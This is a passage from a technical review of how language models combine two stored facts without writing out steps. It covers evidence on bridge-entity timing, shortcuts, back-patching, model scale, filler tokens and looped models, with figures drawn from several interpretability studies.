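If the geometry result holds, the pair of relations in a query matters more than the entities. Almost all the film examples looked direct, so a film's fame or its co-occurrence with a year apparently made little difference. But Khandelwal and Pavlick chose well-known films and kept only correct answers, so they had few obscure films to compare. The bridge's visibility can also vary a lot within one task, as it does in adding and doubling, and an average for the task can't explain that variation.

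For the Olympics question, the shift would be the same for Johansson and Rihanna, and the possible answers are about twenty host countries, so the geometry view would probably predict the direct route for both. Under the co-occurrence view, the route depends on how often each person appears with the right country, so it could differ between the two.

A correlation across tasks may also disappear among the examples within a task. Rohweder and colleagues used a readout of what a model is ready to output about a subject after the neutral words "is known for". Across 28 single-hop relations in OLMo 3 7B, this readout predicted how well a linear formula reproduced the model's answers (ρ = 0.74). For individual facts within a relation, the median correlation was only 0.24, with a range from −0.40 to 0.66. They attribute part of this drop to ambiguous names and uninformative first tokens, which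 could also affect two-hop tests. Khandelwal and Pavlick could check for this by comparing the cosine similarity and the bridge's visibility for each example within a task.

### Prompts that name the relations

The Olympics question mentions a birth year and a host country, whereas most of these prompts only show pairs of inputs and outputs. Ten pairs of films and years might make a model more likely to map directly from film to year. Merullo and colleagues note the related idea that solved examples help a model identify a linear map from input to output.

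Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction, such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", on four tasks. The compositionality gap remained but narrowed more steeply in larger models. Changing the prompt's layout without naming the relations made no significant difference in Llama 3 3B. Both comparisons measure accuracy, so they don't show whether an instruction makes the bridge easier to read or changes its relationship with geometry. Biran and colleagues named the relations and could often read the bridge, but they used different queries and a more lenient criterion.

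### Where the geometry comes from

Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that the geometry results from pretraining, and cite the link that Merullo and colleagues found between co-occurrence and linear formulas.

Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, since that would require retraining models on altered text. They found that models can recall facts without a good linear formula. OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but editing a star's hidden state with the formula worked only 44% of the time. On average, a star and its constellation appeared together about 21 times.

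The link was weaker when Rohweder and colleagues tested it on OLMo 3 7B. Co-occurrence correlated at 0.46 with how well the formula worked, compared with 0.57 for the object's frequency alone and 0.14 for the subject's. The two studies used different measures of success and ways of counting, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the newer result gives less reason to single out co-occurrence. Rohweder and colleagues favour salience, meaning how readily the subject brings the answer to mind. On that view, Johansson's nationality would be easier to reach directly than the host of an Olympics in her birth year.

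No one appears to have tested the link for two-hop relations. Khandelwal and Pavlick's extreme cases fit the co-occurrence view, since a director's biography often gives a birth year and a list of films, while writers rarely have a reason to put an English word and the Spanish for its opposite on the same page. But those cases also differ in many other ways.

Useful geometry may not need co-occurrence at all. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, contrast two ways to store a link between entities u and v, whose embeddings are Φ(u) and Φ(v):

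lookup table: score = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

geometric memory: score = Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v)

A lookup table stores the links in W, so its embeddings can be arbitrary, and a pair that never appeared together scores near zero. Geometric memory stores the links in the positions of the embeddings. For example, if three vectors of length 1 place Johansson at 0°, 1984 at 30° and the United States at 60°, each neighbouring pair scores cos 30° ≈ 0.87. Johansson and the United States score cos 60° = 0.5, even if no document mentions both.

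Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained transformers on the individual links of a large graph whose branches all start at one root, along with some complete paths from the root to the end of a branch. The models could then produce the path to an endpoint even when that path was not in the training data. The researchers attribute this to embeddings that reflect distances across the whole graph, which turn a long chain of lookups into roughly one step. They found such geometry even in models trained only on the links, and can't fully explain why models learn it instead of a lookup table. The evidence comes from symbolic tasks, and they describe results on natural language as mixed.

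There is probably a limit to how many combined relations embeddings can hold. With 16 relations, there are 256 two-hop combinations and 65,536 four-hop ones. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) tested one-layer models on questions with up to four hops and 16 relations. Models with trainable embeddings were almost perfect when they wrote out the steps. The paper argues that writing out the steps avoids an exponentially growing load on the embeddings. A deeper network can also spread the hops over its layers if the bridge forms early enough for later layers to use it, so it has less need to store every combination in advance.

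## The case that the layer at which the bridge resolves decides

The Olympics question takes two lookups, and a model has to fit both into a fixed number of layers. If the model finds 1984 too late, the layers that could have used it to find the host have already run. The model could still answer "the United States", but only by a good guess or through a direct link from Johansson's name to the answer.

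On this view, whether a model takes a shortcut or works step by step depends on the layer at which the bridge resolves, meaning the layer by which the model has identified it. Anything that delays this, such as an obscure head entity or awkward wording, makes the shortcut more likely.

### Timing in right and wrong answers

Biran and colleagues proposed this idea in 2024. For each of six models, they compared two groups of queries. In one group, the model answered both the first hop and the full query correctly. In the other, it answered each hop correctly on its own but failed on the full query. They used Patchscopes to find the first layer where the bridge was readable at the end of the first-hop description. The last two columns of the table show the results of back-patching, which is explained below.

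| Model | Layers | Bridge layer, right answers | Bridge layer, wrong answers | Failures fixed at end of first hop | Failures fixed at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

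In four models, the bridge appeared at a later layer on average when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier. Only LLaMA 3 8B shows a large delay relative to its number of layers. The averages exclude queries where Patchscopes never detected the bridge, which made up 22% to 59% of each group.

Biran and colleagues also looked for the layer at which information first moves from the end of the first hop to the last token, partly by blocking attention between the two positions in windows of seven layers. When LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge became readable at layer 8.9 on average, and the movement first showed at layer 10.2. When it answered incorrectly, the movement came first, at layer 7.5, and the bridge became readable at layer 11.9. In those cases, information seems to have reached the last token before the bridge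 was ready.

But the blocking test was looser for wrong answers, where any change in the text counted. For right answers, blocking attention counted only if it made the answer wrong. This difference could make the movement look earlier than it was.

### Running the layers again

If late layers lack the facts for the second hop, sending the bridge back to earlier layers should help. Back-patching does this without telling the model what the bridge is. For the Johansson question it would work like this:

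1. Run the question and save the hidden state at "born" from a late layer, such as layer 20.
2. Run the same question again.
3. At an earlier layer, such as layer 8, overwrite the state at "born" with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and check the answer.

Layers 9 to 20 now process that position a second time, starting from a state that may already contain 1984. Biran and colleagues did this at the end of the first hop and, separately, at the last token. The second pass corrected 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and position.

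These percentages count a failure as fixed if any pair of source and target layers gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, and an 80-layer model has over 3,000. With that many attempts, some of the fixes may be luck, and the study doesn't compare them with the same number of arbitrary changes to the hidden state. The success rates also don't match the delays in resolving the bridge. Pythia 6.9B has the highest success rate at the end of the first hop, although its bridges resolved earlier in wrong answers than in right ones.

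In the LLaMA models, patching the last token worked better than patching the end of the first hop. This is a slight problem for the theory, because the last token may already hold the answer. Patchscopes could decode the answer there in 33–65% of the failures across the six models. In those cases, the second pass may only have strengthened an answer the model had already found. Liu and colleagues interpret back-patching in roughly this way, suggesting that it makes the answer easier to recall in early layers, whether or not the bridge resolved late.

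Even so, back-patching is good evidence that some failures come from the order in which the network applies its layers. The model already has the facts it needs, and running the same weights again often produces the answer. The cause may be what the upper layers have learned to do rather than how many are left, as the work on training mismatch suggests. Either way, the experiment turns wrong answers into right ones, so it can't show that a late bridge makes a shortcut more likely.

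### How late is too late

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* tests the deadline more directly by controlling the layer at which the bridge becomes available. The experiment inserts the model's own state for the correct bridge at the end of the first-hop description, one layer at a time. In Llama 3 8B, inserting it at layers 0 to 10 raised accuracy from 3% to as much as 26%, compared with 33% when the question named the bridge. The benefit shrank after layer 10, and late insertions failed. The useful range ended at layer 10 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 12 in Qwen3-8B.

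The accuracies are low because the questions included second-hop facts that the models didn't know. The deadline for resolving the bridge is clearer in a test where the researcher taught Qwen3-4B an invented relation, "holiday destination". Inserting the bridge at layers 8 to 16 raised accuracy from 10% to 80%, but inserting it at layer 24 or later gave at most 17%.

A deadline near layer 10 fits Biran and colleagues' results for LLaMA 3 8B, where the bridge resolved on average at layer 8.9 when the answer was right and 11.9 when it was wrong. The two studies used different queries and methods, so the close match may be partly coincidence. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had earlier seen a similar pattern in Vicuna 13B, using only 46 queries. Inserting the result of the first hop worked best at layers 6 to 16 and didn't work at late layers.

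A result in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) suggests a plausible reason for the deadline. When Llama 3.1 70B processed maths problems, skipping a single layer in the second half of the network at earlier positions had almost no effect on the computation at later ones. If two-hop queries work the same way, a representation of 1984 that forms at "born" in the second half will hardly reach the final "is".

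The bridge also has to last through later layers, and the layer at which it first becomes readable doesn't show whether it does. In Qwen2.5-7B, the second hop starts reading the bridge by about layer 10 and continues until about layer 24. When *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* trained the model to form a newly taught bridge at layer 10, the representation had drifted away by layer 24. Accuracy was 57–59%, compared with 71% when the training target was at layer 24. Training at the later layer also changed the layers below it, so the bridge was in place across more layers.

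### A late bridge can become the answer

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) studied a wording that makes the first hop harder, "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the right answer is Leopold. The model reads "Mozart" first and can't start on the bridge, Maria, until it reaches "mother". With "The spouse of the mother of Mozart is", it has already read both relations by the time it reaches "Mozart".

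They compared how Llama 2 7B ranked three names on 568 queries of this kind, all about people. The right answer ranked first in 52.3% of cases and the bridge in 42.4%. In the other 5.3%, the top name was the equivalent of Constanze, Mozart's own wife, which is the answer if "mother" is dropped from the query.

To trace these errors, Yu and colleagues scored each neuron by how much it raises the log-probability of the model's prediction s. If h is the hidden state entering a layer and v is the neuron's contribution, the score is

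importance(v) = log p(s | h + v) − log p(s | h)

When the model wrongly answered with the bridge, the last token drew more heavily on the upper layers at the position of the first relation ("mother"). The state there is the same as in the simpler prompt "Mozart's mother is", because "spouse" comes later in the prompt. By the upper layers, that state already strongly favours the output "Maria". The last token receives this information at about layer 28, which leaves only layers 28 to 31 to find Maria's spouse. Those layers make Leopold more likely, but they make Maria even more likely.

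So upper layers can do part of the second hop, and Yu and colleagues say their results only partly agree with Biran and colleagues' explanation. A late bridge mostly led to a stepwise computation that stopped halfway. Constanze, the sort of error we would expect from a model that skips the bridge, was about an eighth as common as Maria. Yu and colleagues had removed queries that a shortcut answers correctly, but that wouldn't remove errors like Constanze. Small recent models also stop halfway, such as by answering "Denmark" to the question about Hamlet's capital.

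Yu and colleagues then added a component, back attention, that lets a low layer read hidden states from higher layers before the model runs again. They trained it at layer 6 and left the rest of the model unchanged. On Biran and colleagues' queries, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 11.5% to 47.8%, and three other models reached 37–43%. In the Mozart example, the component brought the state at "mother" in layers 27–30 back to layer 6 of the last token, as it should if a late bridge is the problem. But the comparison models had no extra training on these tasks, so some of the gain may come from the training itself.

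### Heads that carry the bridge

A bridge can also form in time without having enough influence on the last token. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, looked for the attention heads that carry it there. A head is one of the parallel units in an attention layer, and the two models they studied, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, have 5,120 each. They measured each head's importance for the first hop alone (I₁), the second hop alone (I₂) and the full query (I₁₂), then standardised the three measures and combined them:

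score = z(I₁) + z(I₁₂) − z(I₂)

The second-hop question on its own names the bridge, so a head that matters only when the model has to work out the bridge should score high. Further tests left 70 heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen that served all five languages in the study. Most were in the middle of the network, around layers 14 to 38 in Llama and 47 to 57 in Qwen. Replacing their outputs with average values made the right answers much less likely, and the effect was 39 to 89 times that of replacing random heads.

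Kim and colleagues then doubled the heads' output on queries that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language. This corrected an average of 45% of the failures in Llama and 25% in Qwen, compared with 10% and 5% for random heads. The doubling didn't move any state to an earlier layer, so these failures don't seem to come from a lack of layers. The bridge may have been there but had too little effect on the answer.

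It's unclear exactly what was wrong, though. The heads' outputs were almost the same size in successes and failures, so the signal may have pointed in the wrong direction rather than being too weak. The researchers also didn't check whether the bridge had formed in the failed runs.

These heads also may not all carry the bridge. A head that carries facts about Johansson straight to the last token would score highly too, since her name appears in the first hop and the full query but not in the second hop. Using Patchscopes, the researchers confirmed that the bridge was readable in the layers of the language-specific heads, but they didn't apply that check to the shared ones. They excluded queries that the model could answer without the head entity or the first relation. This makes a direct link from the head entity to the answer less likely, but it doesn't rule out a link that contributes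 to the answer without being enough to produce it.

### When the answer appears first

If the network resolves the hops in order, the bridge should appear at an earlier layer than the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this on MQuAKE queries with two to four hops. In four-hop queries that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the answer first became readable at layer 4.24 on average, at the last token. The first bridge became readable later, at layer 5.61, at the end of the head entity's name. They call this reversed order layer-order inversion. When they filtered out the least relevant 90% of Patchscopes outputs, the gap shrank to between 0.2 and 0.8 layers, but the answer still appeared first.

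They report no inversion on two-hop queries, which matches the average layers of 4.61 for the bridge and 10.11 for the answer. Individual queries follow this pattern less consistently. The table covers the queries where both entities were readable.

| Hops | Queries | Answer readable before the first bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% |

We can't conclude that the model took a shortcut on 37% of the two-hop queries, because a single accidental Patchscopes match can determine the first layer at which an entity appears, especially if the answer is common, such as a country. The model may also recall the answer early without using it.

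To test whether early recall affects the output, Liu and colleagues replaced single activations with ones from a run in which they had added noise to the head entity. In GPT-J, replacing early activations at the last tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing those at the head entity, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the last tokens mattered much less than the head entity. So early recall of the answer seems to influence the output considerably in GPT-J, the weaker model, but only a little in Llama 3 8B.

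Their explanation is that the early layers recall many related entities at once, including entities from later hops. Each new token adds context that can bring up more of them. Attention in the deeper layers then selects the answer from this pool. On this account, the orderly sequence that Biran and colleagues found is only the most likely pattern, and the two routes may not be as separate as they seem. Liu and colleagues write the probability of the answer as a sum over paths:

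P(answer) ≈ P(stepwise) × P(answer | stepwise) + P(direct) × P(answer | direct) + other paths

P(answer | stepwise) is the product of the probabilities that each hop succeeds. If each hop succeeds 80% of the time, two hops both succeed 64% of the time and four all succeed 41% of the time. The direct path has no such product, so it can matter more on longer queries even if the model has plenty of layers. So an increase in inversion with the number of hops is weak evidence of a layer limit.

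Their accuracy figures also don't suggest a strict limit. Among queries whose single facts Llama 3 8B knew, it correctly answered 59% of those with two hops, 41% of those with three and 41% of those with four. If the model were running out of layers, we would expect accuracy to fall between three hops and four, unless direct recall made up the difference.

Other studies disagree about whether more hops use more layers. Csordás and colleagues found that the depth at which models do their important computation didn't increase with the number of hops in MQuAKE. By contrast, the small models that Yao and colleagues trained on facts about invented people looked up each entity in turn. Changing the first entity mattered most in layer 1, and changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) varied the difficulty more carefully and used one-token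 answers, and its results partly differ from those of Csordás and colleagues. But its questions are about family relationships stated in the prompt, so the models didn't have to recall the facts from memory.

### Which bridges form early

Very little is known about this. Biran and colleagues sampled several types of bridge but report only one average for each model and outcome. Yang and colleagues found that country bridges are readable more often than year bridges, but that doesn't mean they are readable at an earlier layer.

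A bridge whose name takes more than one token may resolve at a later layer. In a study of single facts, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that one-token answers first appeared at layer 15 in Pythia 6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B, while the first token of longer answers appeared at layer 25 in both. If the same holds for bridges, a year that the tokenizer splits in two would resolve later than a country with a one-token name. But the study measured answers that the model outputs, and a bridge may be usable well before the layer at which the model could output it.

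Wording probably matters too, since "Mozart's mother's spouse" delays the first hop. Changing the wording would be a useful test because it keeps the entities, their frequencies and their co-occurrence the same.

The final position may also be able to use a bridge that resolves late. *Relation Before Entity* found that when models recall a single fact, the relation starts to control the output at the last token earlier than the entity does, by 31–44% of the network's depth. A model could therefore start working on "host country" at the last token before the bridge, 1984, reaches it. The insertion experiments suggest that there is a limit to how late the bridge can arrive.

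### From a late bridge to a shortcut

A late bridge can increase the share of correct answers that come from shortcuts without increasing the number of shortcuts. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 queries with early bridges correctly step by step and 10 by shortcut. Of 100 queries with late bridges, it answers 5 correctly step by step and 10 by shortcut. The shortcut share of its correct answers rises from 20% to 67% only because it gets fewer answers right step by step.

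A late bridge could also let an existing shortcut decide the answer. For Rihanna, say the bridge, 1988, normally adds 4 logits to South Korea, and a direct link adds 2 to Barbados. If the bridge resolves too late and adds only 1, the model answers "Barbados", even though the direct link is no stronger than before. If this were common, queries with late bridges should produce many errors like "Barbados". In Yu and colleagues' results, the more common error is the bridge itself, which here would be "1988".

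Researchers haven't yet compared the layer at which the bridge resolves with the route the model takes on individual queries. The teams led by Biran, Yu and Kim each filtered out shortcut-prone queries before they looked inside the models, so their data contain few of the shortcut cases this comparison needs. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* examines individual questions, but it relates the state of the bridge to accuracy rather than to the route.

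That study also has an experiment that comes close to measuring the route. The experiment used two-hop questions that three unedited models answered correctly, and stopped all later positions from attending to the bridge position. When the block began in the early layers, the models lost 40–48% of their correct answers. The remaining answers stayed correct, perhaps because the models used shortcuts or recomputed the bridge at later tokens from the rest of the description. Sorting the same questions by the layer at which the bridge resolved would show whether answers with late bridges stay correct under the block more often, as the layer view predicts.

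A stronger test would delay the bridge. For the Rihanna question, researchers could keep 1988 out of the hidden state at "born" until layer 10, 15 or 20 and record the model's answer each time. If a late bridge leads to a shortcut, the answer should change from "South Korea" to "Barbados" or "the United States" as the delay grows.

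## The case for model scale and extra computation

When LLaMA 3 70B answered correctly in Biran and colleagues' tests, it had about 53 layers left for the second hop once the bridge became readable, compared with about 23 for LLaMA 3 8B. The larger model also knows more facts. Both advantages should help it get from Johansson to 1984 and from 1984 to the United States, so we might expect larger models to work step by step more often.

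But a model with more parameters can also store more direct associations. In Merullo and colleagues' study of single facts, OLMo 7B needed less than half as many co-occurrences as OLMo 1B before a simple linear map from subject to object worked almost perfectly. If the same holds for pairs like Johansson and the United States, a larger model needs fewer documents that mention both to form a shortcut.

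### The two hops in LLaMA-2

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested each hop separately in LLaMA-2 7B, 13B and 70B, using the same 45,595 prompts for all three models. In one prompt, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge between the two hops is Stevie Wonder.

For the first hop, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the bridge's first token at the end of the description. They then changed the song to "Thriller", or changed "singer" to "plagiarist", and checked whether the bridge was more probable with the original prompt. A model that didn't recall the bridge would pass this test about half the time.

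For the second hop, they compared the model's output probabilities for the two-hop prompt (P₂) with those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" (P₁):

consistency = −½ H(P₂, P₁) − ½ H(P₁, P₂)

H is the cross-entropy, so the score is higher when the two outputs are more alike. The researchers nudged the hidden state in the direction that makes the bridge more probable and checked whether consistency rose. The table shows each test's success rate, in percent, at the layer where that rate was highest.

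| Test | Chance | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, head entity changed | 50 | 71 | 72 | 78 |
| First hop, relation changed | 50 | 63 | 64 | 76 |
| Second hop | 50 | 64 | 65 | 61 |

Larger models were better at recalling the bridge but not at using it. The number of question types with a second-hop rate above 80% fell from ten of 52 in the 7B model to five in the 70B model.

This is some evidence against the idea that scale favours the stepwise route, but it is limited. The prompts weren't restricted to facts the models had learned, so the first-hop rate may have risen partly because the 70B model can name the singers of more songs. The second-hop test also records only whether consistency rose, so a nudge that barely changes the output counts the same as one that changes the answer. The bridge could therefore have a much larger effect in the 70B model without raising the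 second-hop rate.

Another problem is how late in the model these rates peaked. In the 7B model, the first-hop rate with a changed head entity peaked in the last layer, whose output at the end of the description can't reach the answer. The second-hop rate peaked one layer earlier, which leaves only one layer to use the bridge. In later experiments on models of similar size, inserting the correct bridge helped only in much earlier layers.

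The study also does not measure the shortcut. Yang and colleagues say that the pathway they tested may not be what mainly determines the answer.

### Accuracy on facts the models know

Later studies of model size mostly measured accuracy. For SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues compared models within a family using only queries for which every model answered both single-fact questions correctly and no model appeared to be guessing. Latent composability was 6.7 percentage points higher for GPT-4o than for GPT-4o mini, and 2.4 points higher for Gemini 1.5 Pro than for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Larger Mistral and Qwen 2.5 models did only slightly better than smaller ones. Size helped much more when the models wrote out their steps.

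Those small gains come from a dataset in which nearly every bridge is a year. Across the models in the study, composability rose steeply with the number of single facts a model knew when the bridge was a country (a normalised slope of 0.78), but hardly at all when it was a year (0.02). With chain of thought, the slopes were 0.67 for countries and 0.70 for years. Larger models tend to know more facts, though knowledge is only a rough proxy for size. Perhaps scale helps mainly with bridges that models have already learned to use in training.

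SOCRATES can't show whether scale also strengthens shortcuts, because its filters remove most of the queries where a shortcut would help.

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the compositionality gap without filtering out shortcuts. Their four tasks were giving the Spanish for a word's antonym, adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, naming the capital of the country a park is in, and giving the birth year of a book's author. They tested each model on 100 examples per task.

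| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B and 405B | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 1B and 32B | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

In the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, each increase in size brought a smaller improvement than the last. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 405B model showed no improvement over Llama 3 70B.

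These figures may understate the benefit of size, because the gap is measured only on examples where the model gets each single step right. If Llama 3 1B can name the writer of only the most famous books, its gap covers only those books, while the 405B model's gap also covers obscure ones. The comparison on SOCRATES avoids this problem by giving the models in each family the same queries.

DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick allowed them up to 2,000 tokens for this, so the models' smaller gaps aren't evidence of better latent reasoning. The remaining gap is more surprising. The prompts showed only pairs, such as books and years, so the models may sometimes have misjudged the task.

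Newer models still have trouble combining facts from memory. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested large open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with reasoning turned off. The models answered 37–64% of two-hop questions correctly when they knew both facts, and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops.

Some of the two-hop answers could be shortcuts. Detkov and colleagues removed chains whose head and answer had a direct link in Wikidata, but they don't describe checking whether the two appeared together in training text. Their example of a two-hop question asks when the director of *Jaws* was born, and Khandelwal and Pavlick almost never found a readable bridge for questions of this kind, even when the model answered correctly.

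The models did much better when the prompt stated the facts. All three answered every two-hop question correctly when the prompt used invented names and included 16 other chains as decoys. The table gives the range of their scores on six-hop questions.

| Where the facts were | Six-hop accuracy |
|---|---|
| In memory only | 2–6% |
| In the prompt, with invented names | 4–29% |
| In the prompt, with real names | 36–71% |

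Real names let a model use its memory as well as the prompt, which could help it either follow each step or take a shortcut. The prompt contains both the right answer and the answers to the decoy chains, and the model may favour whichever one it already associates with the head entity.

Detkov and colleagues also gave 15 models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, a list of links between randomly labelled points. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron almost always succeeded when asked to name a point directly linked to the starting point, but only 9–40% of the time when asked for a point exactly two links away. The other 12 models showed the same drop. The problem therefore persisted across a more than 3,000-fold range in size, at least on a task where memorised associations are useless.

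### Size with the same training data

Larger models often differ from smaller ones in more than size. Developers may train them on more text or on a different mixture, which changes how often Johansson appears with the United States in the training data and how much training the model gets on 1984.

Allen-Zhu (2026) largely removed this difference in *Physics of Language Models* by training Transformers with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each from the same dataset. In one test, the models read three people's birth years and statements that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. Answering the question required combining two of these facts. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

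Only the 8-billion-parameter models clearly did better than guessing, scoring about 50%. They lost most of this advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. So size helped a little when the data came from the same source. The models that Detkov and colleagues tested answered two-hop questions from the prompt perfectly, but they were far larger and were trained differently, so we can't tell which difference mattered more. Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of reasoning to the training data from an early stage.

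Controlling the data still wouldn't make accuracy a measure of the mix. In the earlier invented example, the bridge adds 4.0 logits to the United States' lead over South Korea, and the direct link adds 2.0. Here are two ways a larger model might differ:

| Model | From the bridge | From the direct link | Total lead | Bridge's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 67% |
| Large, both grow equally | 6.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 67% |
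| Large, direct link grows more | 6.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 50% |

Both larger models would be more accurate on questions like this one. The mix of shortcut and stepwise work is unchanged in the first model but has shifted towards the shortcut in the second, even though the second model's stepwise route has also become stronger.

The LLaMA-2 study seems to come closest to measuring the route across sizes of one model family on the same queries. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the bridge's visibility in Llama 3 3B and 8B, but only on examples that each model answered correctly, and they used the results to test the geometry hypothesis. No published study appears to have swapped the bridge in several sizes of one family and compared how much the answer changed.

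Allen-Zhu's Transformers would suit such a study because their training data comes from the same dataset and the trained models are public. But even the largest may answer too few two-hop questions from memory for the study to work.

### Dots between the question and the answer

A model can also do more computation without being larger. One way is to put filler tokens, such as a row of dots or "1 2 3 4 5", between the question and the answer. The model computes a new set of hidden states for each token, so it can use more positions for computation before it answers.

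In early tests on commercial models, replacing chain of thought with dots gave no benefit. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes later tests by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which newer models did benefit from filler without being trained to use it. On three-hop questions, counting up to 300 as filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

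*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that Greenblatt also found that repeating the question can help. Word order could be part of the reason, because when the model reaches "Mozart" in a second copy of "Mozart's mother's spouse is", it has already read both relations.

Brauer and colleagues tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The table shows accuracy in percent without filler and with it.

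| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Adding two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21.1 → 24.1 | 27.3 → 35.6 |
| Solving a chain of equations given in the prompt | 31.1 → 61.0 | 18.4 → 36.4 |

Filler placed before the question didn't help. That makes sense if the model uses the extra positions to process the question, which it can't do before the question appears.

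The models' internals also fit this explanation. At layer 40 in DeepSeek V3, as much as 15.8% of the attention from the answer position went to the question when there was no filler. With filler, this fell to 3–4%, and 13–18% went to the filler tokens, which had attended to the question. When the task was to add two atomic numbers, the logit lens showed the first number at the early filler dots, the second at later ones and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts without combining them.

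Brauer and colleagues then tested whether the model uses what it stores at the filler positions. They paired questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" with questions that add 93 to a different recalled number. They then copied the keys and values that attention reads at those positions from the first question's run into the second's. In the second run, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place, and the model gave it as its answer in 13% of cases.

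This resembles swapping the bridge, but the copied data could also contain the finished sum, which would be the same in both runs. A further test on the task with two atomic numbers makes that less likely, because copying only the positions where one of the two numbers was readable produced most of the effect.

Unlike chain of thought, filler can't feed an intermediate result back into the early layers. Information moves from one dot to the next only by going up through the layers. If 1984 first forms at layer 25 of one dot, the next dot can use it from layer 26 onwards, but not at layer 10, where the model may look up the host. If the model writes "1984" instead, that token enters at the first layer, so the value is available by layer 10. In the equation task, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of depth with filler as without it, but were spread over more positions. So filler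 may give the model more room for each lookup, but it shouldn't help when the bridge forms too late for the next one.

It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from extra computation. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on multiplication, arithmetic and counting variables in code, and found that filler improved results by up to 13 percentage points. Which filler worked best depended on the model, the task and the number of solved examples in the prompt. When Qwen3-235B did multiplication without examples, filler still helped even when it couldn't attend to any earlier text, so the filler positions couldn't have been working on the question. The benefit may have come from a change in how the model spread its attention, or in the position of the answer.

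These tasks leave little room for a shortcut. Hardly anyone writes about Mozart's age at death plus 93, so there is no direct link between question and answer for the extra computation to replace. The Rihanna question would be a more informative test of which route the extra computation helps. If filler mainly helps the stepwise route, adding dots should change some answers from "Barbados" to "South Korea". If it helps both routes equally, fewer answers should change.

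### Running the same layers again

A looped model passes its hidden states through some of its layers more than once, which adds depth without adding parameters. If the bridge entity forms late in the first pass, the early layers can use it in the second. Back-patching has a similar effect by copying a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one, and it corrected many failed two-hop answers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* proposes looping as a remedy for two-hop failures because looping makes the layers represent entities in the same way, as weight sharing did in the paper's small transformer.

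OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, reportedly uses looping. It can answer some four- and five-hop questions without writing out any steps, including many that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly always gets wrong. The small gains from scale on SOCRATES are therefore a poor guide to the best current models. The reason for Astra's improvement isn't clear, though OpenAI attributes it to greater general intelligence rather than looping. Because Astra's weights are private, outside researchers can't swap a bridge inside it to test how much its answers depend on the intermediate steps.

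## Whether the two routes are separate at all

Every explanation so far assumes that a model has two routes and asks what shifts the balance between them. But a network could produce the same behaviour in at least three ways:

- Selection: the network uses one route on each query and the other contributes nothing.
- Parallel routes: both run on every query, and their contributions to the answer add up.
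- A single recall process: the network recalls whatever fits the query and the entities it has already recalled, and the result only looks like a chain of steps or a shortcut.

Liu and colleagues favour a single process, in which a shortcut occurs when early recall of the answer decides the output. Recalling the bridge entity also makes the network more likely to recall the answer early, so the two kinds of recall can't vary independently.

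Removing the bridge should have a different effect in each case. In the earlier invented example, the United States leads South Korea by 6.0 logits on the Johansson question. The table shows the lead that would remain after each removal.

| Picture | Bridge removed | Direct link removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, stepwise query | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Selection, shortcut query | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
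| Parallel routes | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
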